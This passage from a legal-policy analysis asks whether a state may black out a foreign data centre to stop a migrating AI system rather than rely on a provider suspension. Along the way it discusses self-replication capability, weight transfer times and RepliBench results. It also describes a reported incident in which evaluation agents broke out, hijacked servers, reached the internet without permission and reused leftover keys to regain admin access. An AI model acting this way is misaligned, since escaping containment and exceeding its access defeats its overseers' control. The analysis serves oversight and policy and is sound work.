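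It is less clear that stopping the system directly counts as a countermeasure. If State A breaks into the provider's software and ends the workload, it does what State B was obliged to do without pressing State B to do it. State A can argue that the operation ends State B's breach, which is the law's aim. State B can answer that Article 49 allows a state only to induce compliance, not to perform another state's obligation itself. The wording favours State B, although a court might hesitate to condemn a brief suspension that saved lives.

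Article 49 also requires that countermeasures, as far as possible, allow the state taking them to resume performing its obligations later. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that can choose between several lawful and effective countermeasures should select one that permits this. This is a preference among effective measures, but for reversibility rather than the least harm.

A provider-level suspension does well on both reversibility and harm to bystanders, but the two criteria can conflict. State A could restore power to a district after a day, so the cut looks reversible even if people died during the outage. Deleting the system's weights is permanent but might not hurt any bystander. Article 49 protects the legal relationship between the two states, so it is a poor guide to how much patients will suffer.

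Article 51 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. In the Danube case, Hungary abandoned a joint project, and Czechoslovakia responded by damming the river on its own territory and diverting between 80 and 90 per cent of the water into a canal. The International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate, despite Hungary's breach, because it deprived Hungary of a fair portion of a shared river. The court did not examine whether a smaller diversion would have persuaded Hungary to return to the project.

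So a measure can be commensurate with the injury even though a milder one would have worked. If State B's refusal to act has allowed the system to disable a dozen hospitals in State A, shutting down a building for a few hours may be commensurate. The provider's offer would have defeated State A's plea of necessity, but it doesn't by itself rule out the shutdown under Article 51.

Passing over the milder measure still counts against State A indirectly. According to the Commission's commentary, a clearly disproportionate measure may show that the state wanted to punish, which Article 49 forbids. State A would have trouble explaining why it shut down a hospital's servers to obtain a suspension that was already on offer. But this is an inference about State A's motives, which is weaker than a rule requiring it to choose the milder measure.

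Article 50 excludes countermeasures that involve force or that affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights. State A can't justify endangering patients' lives by pointing to their government's breach. This could rule out the site cut even if the cut were commensurate with State A's injury. Article 50 protects the payment processor less clearly, because losing a day's business rarely involves fundamental rights.

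A countermeasure also excuses a breach only towards the state that committed the original wrong. If the building holds State D's tax records and shutting it down violates an obligation to State D, State B's wrongdoing does not excuse that violation. The commentary accepts that some side effects on others are unavoidable, and a third state whose own rights are unaffected has no claim. Taking a narrow measure in a shared data centre makes State A much less likely to have to justify itself to several governments.

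### Notice and urgent countermeasures

Article 52 requires State A to call on State B to meet its obligations, notify it of any decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate before taking them. The call alone might achieve the suspension.

State A may skip the notification and the offer to negotiate if it needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights, but on the Commission's wording it must still make the initial demand. Some governments want more freedom in cyber operations. In his 2018 speech, Jeremy Wright denied that a state must always give prior notice, partly because notice could expose sensitive capabilities. Warning State B's government is unlikely to help an AI system that has no connection with that government, but it could if the system is reading the government's messages.

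The exception for urgency has its own necessity requirement, because it allows a state to take only those urgent measures that "are necessary to preserve its rights". The commentary's example is temporarily freezing assets. Suspending a workload while the provider keeps the disks is closely similar, because it preserves the situation until the two governments can talk. If State A acts without notice, it can defend that suspension much more easily than cutting off the whole site, because the suspension would preserve the same rights.

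State A must end its countermeasures once State B has complied. If the provider stops the system by suspending the account while State B's government is still refusing to act, State B may be responsible for the earlier damage, and State A can demand reparation. But State A could no longer justify cutting off the site as a way to make State B stop the system.

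## Can the system copy itself faster than providers can suspend it?

Whether State A may refuse the provider's offer often depends on whether the suspension would work. A government that prefers to cut off the site can argue that it would not, because the system may have copied itself elsewhere before anyone closes the account. Whether that is true depends on how long a copy takes, how long a suspension takes and when somebody notices. The legal effect of doubt on this point is a separate question.

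### What a second copy needs

A system needs access to its own weights to start a second copy, and many AI agents lack that access. An agent that uses a developer's model over the internet exchanges text with the developer's servers, where the weights stay. It can move its control program to another machine, but every copy still depends on the developer. In the running example, the model runs on the rented accelerators, so the weights are on or near those machines and the system may be able to read them.

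The second copy also needs chips with enough memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights) takes one terabyte at one byte per number. It needs thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or six with 192 gigabytes, not counting the extra memory it uses while running. Storing each number in half a byte halves the total, usually with some loss of quality. The office computers in a hospital could hardly run such a model at a useful speed, even if the system broke into all of them.

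Someone also has to pay for the chips. Cloud companies often limit how many accelerators a new customer can rent, and some check the customer's identity. A stolen account that already has a large allowance avoids both obstacles. Barnett and colleagues list another possible obstacle, building models that run only on specific hardware so that leaked weights would be of little use elsewhere. They rate its technological readiness as low, the grade they give to proposals without a working prototype.

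The time it takes to transfer the weights is an obstacle only if the weights are secret. If the model's developer has published them, the new machine can download them from a public website, and the system only has to send its control program, notes and stolen credentials. These might come to a few megabytes, which would take less than a second to send on an ordinary office connection. Watching for large transfers out of State B would not detect this copying, although the new copy would still need chips and an account.

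### The transfer time against thirty minutes

One terabyte is eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the line's speed in bits per second gives the shortest possible transfer time, which can be compared with the provider's thirty minutes.

| Speed of the line | Time to send one terabyte | Amount sent after thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes | All of it, with time for a second copy |
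| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 225 gigabytes, or 22.5 per cent |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 22.5 gigabytes, or about 2 per cent |

Only on the fastest line would the system finish copying itself before the provider suspended it. At one gigabit a second, the provider would suspend it more than an hour and a half before the copy was complete, and State C would have less than a quarter of the weights, too few for a working model. Real connections are often slower than this, because the slowest part of the route sets the pace and other customers share the line. But large data centres have lines of 10 gigabits a second and more, so State A can't assume that it has hours before the copy is complete.

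Copying time depends as much on the model's size as on line speed. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and copying it over the one-gigabit line would take a little over nine minutes. A smaller model would copy faster and, though usually less capable, may still be able to break into poorly protected systems.

The provider can also slow the transfer before it suspends anything. If it limits the account's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the terabyte takes more than nine days to send. This limit affects only one customer, and the provider can impose it while its lawyers are still reading State A's evidence.

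Traffic records can help State A judge whether the suspected copy in State C exists. If they show that only 50 gigabytes went to the address there, the transfer can't have included a terabyte of secret weights, even compressed. If they show 1.1 terabytes, State A should assume that the weights were included. The records are only useful if they are complete and the system has not altered them.

This comparison favours the provider because it assumes that the system starts copying itself when someone calls the provider. In practice, the system may have started days earlier. Even on the slowest line in the table, a system that nobody notices for a day has already finished, so the time before someone raises the alarm matters more than the thirty minutes.

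### How well models replicate in tests

The best-known figures on whether models can carry out these steps come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute built a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. The report's trend figures use 11 of them, which cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. In some RepliBench tasks, a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud company.

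The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time at the tasks involved in copying itself. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them.

The 60 per cent comes from simplified tasks in controlled environments, so it is not the chance that a model would escape. A real system would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Suppose, for illustration, that replication takes four independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success. A single attempt would succeed about 13 per cent of the time, but ten independent attempts would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one success. A low success rate per attempt is therefore reassuring only if a failed attempt raises the alarm.

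The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried to do so spontaneously. Both findings cover models released up to October 2025, so they are old for this field. OpenAI (2026), in a statement on the Hugging Face break-in, cited a newer evaluation by the institute as showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain complex, multi-step cyber operations over long periods. OpenAI added that the break-in implied these abilities carry over to real systems. The newer evaluation did not test replication, but it is relevant to the weakness found in the earlier tests, which was keeping access to a machine, because that is also a long task with many steps.

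### What the agents did in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of how fast people respond than a test would be, because nobody staged it. The agents obtained several things a migrating AI system would need. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report, and took production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also used accounts on other companies' services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

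Neither OpenAI's July statement nor its August publication, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that a model copied its weights to an outside machine. This does not prove that none did, but both describe less serious thefts in some detail, so it would be surprising if they left out a known theft of weights.

In addition, the agents' goal was to find answers to a test of hacking skill, not to copy themselves. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously, and was not trying to break things. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a system would copy itself if it were trying to.

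Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own servers without knowing whose they were. This took two days after it detected them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. But the agents were running at OpenAI, so they continued there. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

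In the first hours of containment on 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts and ended six computing jobs that the models had created. That day they also blocked any further runs of the evaluation. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the activity, and of models derived from it.

Suspending an account can stop the system only if it is known which provider hosts the system. If the system is in State B and sends commands to a hijacked server in State C, suspending the account in State C removes one of its tools but leaves the system intact.

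Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came eleven days later. In that time, even a 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry almost twelve terabytes. OpenAI blocked the evaluation within about a day of the alert, so most of the delay was in detection.

In late May, an internal team had already noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an evaluation run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's responders found that someone had taken over a shared software service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

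The events of early July are better evidence against one kind of targeted measure, repairing a misused service and then restarting the agents, than against targeted measures in general. OpenAI had taken that approach. If it had kept the agents' jobs suspended, no agents would have been running to find another way out. State A's lawyers could still present the events as proof that targeted measures fail against a capable system.

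On 19 July, in a separate run, agents based on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Suspending a system does not recover what it has stolen or remove what it has stored elsewhere. A reliable suspension therefore also requires changing the passwords and keys for every system that the suspended one could reach, and searching for the material it left behind.

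For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is the same time limit as in the running example. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because investigators knew what to look for by the time it was made. A cloud company would find the thirty-minute limit harder to meet, since it can't normally read the reasoning of a model that a customer runs on rented machines.

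### Why botnets come back

Police and technology companies have much more experience with botnets than with migrating AI systems, and some botnets have returned after large operations against them. In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners used a US court order and help from hosting companies abroad to disable the servers that controlled TrickBot, malware that criminals used to steal credentials and prepare ransomware attacks. Within about a week, Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, including most of the replacements the operators had set up. TrickBot nevertheless remained in use until early 2022.

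In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, another botnet. In April they used that access to remove the malware from infected computers. Emotet returned in November, partly through computers that TrickBot still controlled.

Two famous cases show that disabling 94 per cent of a botnet's known servers may only delay it. They don't establish how often botnets return, since the cases are famous partly because those botnets returned.

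It would be harder for a large model to return in the same way. A piece of malware may be about a megabyte, a millionth the size of a terabyte of weights, and it runs on almost any office computer. Its operators can lose thousands of machines and infect others the following week. Far fewer machines can run a large model, and their owners tend to notice when somebody uses expensive chips without paying.

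Botnets also have human operators. The people behind TrickBot kept the program's source code and their knowledge of how to rebuild the network, neither of which was on the servers that Microsoft disabled. A migrating AI system has no such backup unless another copy is running elsewhere or someone has the weights and wants to restart it. If State A has good reason to think that the only copy is in State B, a successful suspension may therefore stop the system permanently, which Microsoft's operation did not do to TrickBot.

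The difference shrinks for small models and models with published weights. It also shrinks if the system keeps a single copy of the model in one data centre and uses a botnet of ordinary computers to carry out its commands. Suspending the model would then stop new decisions, but the hijacked computers would remain infected, and programs already running on them might keep doing damage.

### Copies elsewhere also defeat a power cut

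The possibility of copying counts against the site cut too, since neither measure in State B stops a copy in State C.

A copy running elsewhere reduces the site cut's advantage over the suspension. Suppose again, using the running example's invented figures, that the suspension has an 80 per cent chance of stopping everything in the building and the site cut has a 95 per cent chance. If no copy exists elsewhere, the site cut is 15 percentage points more likely to end the system. If there is an even chance that a copy is running in State C, the suspension has a 40 per cent chance of ending the system and the site cut 47.5 per cent, so the advantage falls to 7.5 points. If State A is 90 per cent sure of the second copy, the advantage is only 1.5 points, while the hospital loses its records in all three cases.

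This calculation assumes that the chance of a copy elsewhere is the same whichever measure State A chooses, but a slower measure raises that chance. If a crew needs three hours to reach the power supply and the generators, a terabyte will have crossed the one-gigabit line before they arrive. A suspension after thirty minutes would have interrupted the transfer. Waiting to cut the site's power could therefore allow the escape that State A hoped to prevent.

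State A has a better argument for the site cut if it fears a second account in the building or a takeover of the provider's software, but it would need evidence of either. The system's ability to copy itself to other countries is not evidence that it has a second account in the same building.

State A should also consider an intermediate measure. If investigators know the building but not the account, the operator could stop every job that uses accelerators and leave ordinary servers running. A hospital's records and a payment processor's systems would probably keep running, since they mostly use ordinary servers. Other AI customers would lose their service, and these could include a hospital department that uses AI to read scans.

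With the available technology, disabling chips across a data centre is more practical than searching for the job that runs the system. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of data-centre controls, such as switches that disable chips, as high. They rate the readiness of software that monitors or restricts what the chips compute as low, and warn that it may be easier to subvert. These are preliminary estimates for a planned halt to AI development, which would allow more time than an emergency.

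Even without backup generators, a power cut can fail because nobody knows where the system is, as Colgan and colleagues point out. State A can cut power to a site if it knows the building but not the account, whereas a suspension requires it to know the account. But if investigators know neither, cutting power means choosing a whole region and hoping that the system is in it.

### RAND's assessment of the global options

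If copies are running in many countries, a state may be tempted by measures that reach all of them at once, such as the three options in Vermeer's paper for RAND. Vermeer assumed that a rogue AI had already spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. He concluded that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution.

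A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, but the pulse is strongest over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150. The computers might still survive, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it to about a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer thinks the design of large computing facilities may protect them especially well.

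The pulse from nuclear detonations might damage the electricity grid more than the chips, leaving people without power while protected copies of the system recovered. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer suggests that authorities who can identify specific targets might instead cut power to a group of data centres or a region. Even a regional power cut would be less harmful than a nuclear detonation.

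The internet has few central points that anyone could switch off. One way to shut it down globally would be to make the largest backbone networks stop announcing the routes that other networks use to find them. The United States would have to control nearly all of the companies that run these networks at once, and most of them are probably based elsewhere.

Vermeer considers it more feasible to shut down the top level of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run this level, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But other servers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. The shutdown would do more to cut people off from hospital and bank websites than to cut the AI system off from its copies.

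Physically disconnecting networks would be more thorough but probably can't be done quickly enough to help. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, although some would take other routes.

At best, these shutdowns stop the AI system from spreading or coordinating its copies. The existing copies would stay on their machines, and people would have to find and delete them without using the internet.

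Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI tool for use against a rogue AI. One would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and the other would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Both are more targeted than a global shutdown, but they remain speculative. Nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated opponent, and their makers might lose control of them too.

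Vermeer concludes that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one. His paper is a preliminary look at options that one country could use alone at short notice, so it does not rule out better results from many governments acting together. It does suggest that more destructive measures are not necessarily more effective. An electromagnetic pulse would harm bystanders far more than a suspension would, but it might be hardly any more likely to stop every copy.

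### When each measure is more reliable

Before choosing a measure, State A needs to know how many copies exist, whether the weights are secret, how fast the outgoing network connection is, and whether the provider still controls its own software. It can check the last point fairly quickly. If the provider suspends the account and the chips keep drawing power as if they were working, either the command did not take effect or another job is using the chips.

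The measures can also support each other. Immediately limiting the account's traffic gives the provider more time to suspend it, and a warning to the authorities in State C may lead to a second suspension there, which a power cut in State B could not replace.

| Measure | More reliable when | Less reliable when |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-level suspension | The provider knows the accounts and controls its own software, and the weights take longer to send than the account takes to suspend | The system has unknown accounts, uses several providers or has taken over the provider's software |
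| Stopping all accelerator jobs in a building | Investigators know the building but not the account | The system is small enough to run on ordinary servers, or the operator's commands no longer work |
| Routing measure | Large, secret weights are still leaving through a few known lines | The weights are public, the transfer is complete or the system has other routes |
| Site or regional cut | Every copy is inside the area, and crews can stop the grid supply and the generators before a transfer finishes | A copy is running elsewhere, the generators keep going or nobody knows the location |
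| Global internet shutdown | Many governments and network companies act together, and the aim is only to slow the spread | The system can find other routes, or the aim is to remove it |

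## How effective must the milder measure be, and who has to prove it?

In this invented example, the suspension has an 80 per cent chance of success and the site cut has a 95 per cent chance. Neither Article 25 nor its commentary contains a percentage that State A could use to judge whether the suspension is effective enough.

State A's lawyers have to work out whether a milder measure must work as well as the harsher one or only well enough, and whether it must be almost certain to succeed or only likely to. They also have to work out who must prove this, and whether the proof depends on what State A knew when it acted or may include what was learned later.

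### The questions in the *Enron* case

The clearest list of these problems comes from Enron's case against Argentina, which arose from the same crisis as CMS and LG&E. Enron, an American energy company, had invested in Argentine gas pipelines, and in 2007 a tribunal awarded it about 106 million dollars. The economist Sebastián Edwards testified that in January 2002 Argentina could have devalued the peso without converting dollar contracts into pesos, while helping people who had borrowed in dollars. Another economist, Nouriel Roubini, disagreed. The tribunal preferred Edwards's evidence and concluded that Argentina's measures were not "the only way".

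In 2010 a review committee annulled that conclusion and the damages award. It objected that the tribunal had drawn a legal conclusion directly from the opinion of an economist, Edwards. He had listed policies he thought would work, but he was not a lawyer and had not considered whether they counted as alternatives under Article 25. Similarly, in a case against State A, an engineer's testimony that the provider could have suspended the account would not establish whether suspension counted as an alternative under that article.

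The committee then listed questions the tribunal should have decided, including whether the relative effectiveness of the alternatives matters. It imagined a government choosing between a measure that would breach international law but is 90 per cent likely to be 90 per cent effective, and a lawful one that is only 50 per cent likely to be 60 per cent effective. It asked whether the lawful option rules out the plea of necessity, or whether the government can argue that the unlawful one was the only way with "a very high chance of being very effective".

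The committee's example separates the chance that a measure works from how much it achieves if it does. If a measure achieves nothing when it fails, the unlawful option delivers on average 81 per cent of the protection the government wants, and the lawful option 30 per cent. The gap between the suspension, at 80 per cent, and the site cut, at 95 per cent, is much smaller. A tribunal could therefore let the government in the committee's example reject the lawful option and still expect State A to accept the suspension.

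The committee did not answer its own questions. It could annul an award for failing to apply the law or to give reasons, but it was not a court of appeal, and the parties had not argued these points before the tribunal. Its decision is good authority that a tribunal has to address effectiveness, but it does not establish how the tribunal should resolve the issue.

### As effective, or effective enough?

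Under Article 25, the act must be the only way "to safeguard" an essential interest. State A can argue that a suspension does not safeguard its hospitals if it leaves them in more danger than a site cut would. State B can reply that a suspension with an 80 per cent chance of stopping the system is adequate protection, so the site cut is not the only way.

Both readings have uncomfortable results. If any shortfall disqualifies the milder measure, an advantage of one percentage point in the chance of success would entitle State A to black out a district. If adequate protection is enough, State A has to accept some extra danger to its own patients to protect people in another country, and a judge has to decide how much. Arimatsu and Schmitt's condition that the chances be roughly equal is a compromise, but they don't specify how large a difference it allows.

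The wording slightly favours State B. Article 24 covers a ship's captain or pilot who breaks a rule because they have "no other reasonable way" to save the lives of people in their care. Article 25, which covers necessity, does not include the word "reasonable". This suggests that a government pleading necessity has less freedom than a captain to dismiss an option as unreliable, although the commentary does not draw that conclusion.

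Trade law has more detailed rules on this point. Members of the World Trade Organization may restrict trade where this is "necessary" to protect human life or health. The WTO Appellate Body, then the highest tribunal for trade disputes, applied that test in *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres (used tyres given a new tread). These wear out sooner than new tyres and add to the piles of waste tyres, which can catch fire and provide breeding sites for disease-carrying mosquitoes.

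The European Communities, which brought the complaint, suggested that Brazil could collect and dispose of old tyres better. The judges held that a genuine alternative must let Brazil reach its chosen level of protection, which was to reduce the risks as far as possible. Landfill, stockpiling and incineration carried risks of their own, and recycling was too expensive to handle more than a limited number of tyres. Brazil was already taking some of the other suggested steps, such as encouraging retreading at home, but these complemented the ban and could not replace it.

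State A could argue by analogy that it has chosen the lowest risk it can achieve, so a suspension that falls 15 points short is not an alternative. If State A is already blocking the system's known addresses, it could also argue that State B can't propose a routing measure as a substitute for the site cut.

But Brazil was deciding how much risk its own population should face from goods entering its territory, and the foreign companies affected lost sales. State A would be choosing a level of safety for itself, and patients in State B would suffer the harm. Members of the World Trade Organization have accepted each other's right to choose a level of protection in trade matters, but states have made no such general agreement about their data centres.

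"Necessary" is also a looser test than "only way". The WTO Appellate Body says a necessary measure need not be indispensable, but must be much closer to indispensable than to merely making a contribution. A court could sensibly borrow the rule that an alternative must serve the same aim as the harsher measure, without letting State A define that aim as almost no risk. If State A insisted on no risk at all, the site cut would fail as well.

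### Alternatives with an uncertain result

Another trade ruling, *US–Gambling* (2005), is less useful to State A than it looks. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that kept its companies from offering online betting to people in the United States. The United States argued that it needed the laws to protect public morals. The first panel thought the United States should have explored consultations with Antigua. The appeal judges rejected consultations as an alternative, because a process with an uncertain result cannot be compared with a ban.

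State A could quote this against a suspension that has one chance in five of failing. But in the gambling case, nobody knew whether talks would produce any measure. Here, the provider has offered to take a specific measure within thirty minutes, and only its effect is uncertain. An invitation from State B's government to discuss the building's future would be closer to the consultations with Antigua. Even then, State A would need to be careful with the analogy, because the commentary to Article 25 includes cooperation with other states among the available ways of dealing with a danger.

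The treaty that followed the *Torrey Canyon* disaster is a better guide to uncertain measures. The 1969 convention on intervention against oil pollution lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a foreign ship after an accident, if the oil gravely and imminently threatens its coast. Under Article V, the measures must be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage and must not go beyond what is reasonably necessary. To judge proportionality, the state has to consider three things:

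- how extensive and how probable the damage is if it does not act
- how likely the measures are to be effective
- how much damage the measures themselves may cause.

Article V sets no minimum chance of success. A measure that will probably fail may be acceptable if it does hardly any harm and the danger is great, while a very harmful one must be more likely to succeed.

To apply this to State A, suppose that a surviving system has a 40 per cent chance of taking a group of State A's hospitals offline for a day. The site cut takes three hospitals in State B offline for a day, and the suspension affects none of them. These figures are also invented. The table gives the average number of hospital-days lost.

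| Hospitals at risk in State A | After a suspension | After a site cut, in State A | After a site cut, in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The site cut causes more harm than it prevents when ten hospitals are at risk, and prevents more than it causes when a hundred are. The two measures are equal at fifty. The 15-point difference in reliability is the same in both rows, so whether it matters depends on how much damage the system would do.

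Article V doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and an average can obscure that the three hospitals in State B are certain to lose their records while State A's hospitals may never be harmed. Under Article 25, serious harm to State B's essential interests could rule out the site cut even in the second row.

The convention applies to ships on the high seas, so for a data centre on another state's territory it is only an analogy. In *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, Schaller suggests that a special set of rules on cyber emergencies could start from the convention's duties, including those to assess necessity and proportionality, consult and notify those affected, and pay compensation. He thinks a political code of conduct would be a more feasible first step than a treaty.

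### The site cut also has to work

Doubt about the suspension weakens it as an alternative but doesn't prove that cutting the power is any better. In the tyres case, the WTO Appellate Body held that a panel would struggle to find a measure as severe as an import ban necessary unless the measure was apt to make a material contribution to its aim. It rejected Brazil's argument that even a marginal contribution was enough because Brazil wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible.

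The judges did not require Brazil to quantify the contribution. A government can rely on projections, or on reasoning from assumptions that it has tested and supported with evidence. Brazil's assumptions were that new or locally retreaded tyres would replace the imports, that some tyres used in Brazil were fit for retreading, and that Brazilian companies had the capacity to retread them. The judges added that numerical estimates would have been very useful.

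State A could defend the site cut in the same way. It would have to show that the system is running in the building, that a crew can stop both the grid supply and the generators, that the crew can finish before the system copies itself, and that no other copy exists. If each of these four conditions is independently 90 per cent likely to hold, the cut has only about a 66 per cent chance of ending the system.

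State A therefore gains little by arguing that the system has probably already copied itself to State C. If State A is 90 per cent sure that this copy exists, the site cut's advantage shrinks to 1.5 percentage points, and under the trade test a contribution that small would hardly justify taking a hospital network offline.

Proof that the system controls the provider's administration software would help State A much more. The suspension might then have only a 20 per cent chance of working, while the site cut would still have a 95 per cent chance, so their chances would not be roughly equal.

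No known court decision applies the "material contribution" test to a plea of necessity. But the result follows fairly directly from Article 25, because an act that will probably not safeguard an interest is hard to describe as the only way to safeguard it.

### Who has to prove it?

The most settled rule here is that a state relying on a defence has to prove the facts behind it. The International Law Commission's commentary places the burden of proof on the state that wants to justify or excuse its conduct, and the International Court of Justice took the same approach in *Oil Platforms*. The United States had to prove that Iran fired the missile that hit a tanker. Its evidence was insufficient, so it lost that point, even though Iran had not proved that somebody else fired the missile.

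The rule is harder to apply to alternatives, because State A would have to prove a negative, and it can't rule out every measure that an engineer might think of later. The International Court of Justice recognised this kind of problem in the *Diallo* case of 2010. It held that the burden of proof depends partly on the type of facts in dispute, and that a court can't always expect a party to prove that something did not happen.

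According to the WTO Appellate Body, a state defending a trade measure must show that it is necessary, but does not have to begin by ruling out every alternative. The complaining state has to identify alternatives. The defending state can then show that a proposed alternative would not give it the protection it has chosen or is not reasonably available. An alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical, if the state cannot take it, or if it would impose an undue burden on the state, such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. This rule helped the United States in the gambling case. Once the judges had rejected consultations as an alternative, no other proposal remained, and they accepted that the American laws were necessary.

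The *Enron* hearing followed a similar order in practice. The company's expert proposed the alternatives, and the tribunal was not satisfied that none of them had been available to Argentina. A court hearing a claim against State A would probably follow this order too, because it is a sensible way to handle the evidence, though the court would be borrowing the procedure from trade law. If the evidence on a serious alternative were evenly balanced, State A should lose, because it made the plea.

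In the running example, State B could easily name an alternative by producing the provider's message offering the suspension. State A would then have to explain why the suspension was not good enough. State A couldn't rely on cost, as a state sometimes can in trade law.

State A may struggle to get the evidence, because the account records and server logs are in State B. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when another state's exclusive control of its territory makes direct proof impossible. So if State B refuses to hand over the logs, State A could rely on what it can observe from outside, such as continuing attacks from the building's addresses after the provider claimed to have closed the account. This rule would not help State A prove facts about its own cyber agency. If State A claims that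 the agency could not have stopped a single workload but keeps the supporting documents secret, a court may well remain unconvinced.

How much proof State A needs is less certain, because international courts have no single standard. The International Court of Justice requires fully conclusive evidence for accusations of exceptional gravity, such as genocide, but a dispute about whether a suspension would have worked is not that kind of accusation. The commentary to Article 25 requires the state to have "clearly established" the danger, but contains no matching phrase for the absence of alternatives.

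### What State A knew at the time

According to the same passage of the commentary, well-informed experts may disagree, where the science is uncertain, about whether a danger exists, how serious it is, and whether the proposed measure is the only one available. A state may still plead necessity if the danger is clear from "the evidence reasonably available at the time".

Judges should therefore assess the danger from State A's position when it acted. The commentary does not expressly apply the same test to alternatives, but the test presumably covers them too, since the passage mentions disagreement about both the danger and the alternatives.

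"Reasonably available" also covers evidence that State A did not have but could easily have obtained. If its officials never asked the provider who else used the building, they can't defend the site cut by saying they didn't know about the hospital.

The *Enron* committee listed three ways to judge whether an alternative existed:

- The tribunal decides for itself, with all the knowledge it has at the date of its award.
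- It asks what a reasonable and suitably qualified decision-maker would have concluded from the information available at the time.
- It gives the government a margin of appreciation and asks only whether its conclusion was reasonably open to it.

Suppose State A consults five engineers. Three expect the suspension to work, and two believe the system has taken over the provider's software. A tribunal using hindsight would ignore this disagreement and look at what investigators found afterwards. Under the reasonable decision-maker test, State A would probably have to treat the suspension as an alternative, unless the two engineers had better evidence than their colleagues. If the tribunal allowed a margin of appreciation, State A could follow the two engineers' view.

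In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that the state concerned is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions for necessity. State A's sincere belief is therefore not enough by itself. The holding doesn't clearly rule out a margin of appreciation, since a court applying one would still check whether the belief was reasonable.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is closest to the reasonable decision-maker test. It allows a state to act only when a reasonable state in the same or similar circumstances would act. Schaller explains in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that this standard leaves room for some uncertainty about whether the harm will occur. He also discusses Caroline Foster's proposal to be more lenient when the uncertainty is scientific than when the harm depends on what a person decides to do next. Unknown computer code resembles a scientific problem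 in some ways, but Schaller warns that extra leniency in cyber cases could seriously increase the risk of escalation.

A migrating AI system fits neither of Foster's categories well. No person decides its next step, but engineers may be unable to predict it by studying the system. State A could call this scientific uncertainty and ask for leniency. Schaller's warning applies to that request too, because the affected government in State B may be equally unsure whether State A is telling the truth about the system.

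Trade law is a poor guide to whether later evidence should count. The WTO Appellate Body tied the assessment to the evidence that exists when the judges make their analysis, and it let the panel consider a technical note that a Brazilian agency had issued during the proceedings. That approach makes sense for an import ban that is still in force, but a six-hour shutdown is over long before a court hears the case.

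If the court uses the evidence available at the time, State B would have to challenge State A's estimate of the suspension's chance of success, for example by showing that State A had ignored the provider's readings or assumed the worst without checking. Showing that the suspension would have worked would not be enough, since even a measure with a 20 per cent chance sometimes succeeds.

### When the danger was not real

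State A may also be wrong about the facts. Suppose it shuts down the building remotely, and what it took for a migrating AI system turns out to be a security company's authorised test, with every copy confined to machines the company rents. State A's evidence was good enough that any careful government would have believed it. Lawyers disagree about whether such an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state.

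Schmitt quotes the International Law Commission's view that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it has wrongly concluded that another state broke the law. The Commission added that the same is true of other defences, which would include the plea of necessity. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts agreed about countermeasures, partly because they wanted to discourage countermeasures and feared escalation. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake.

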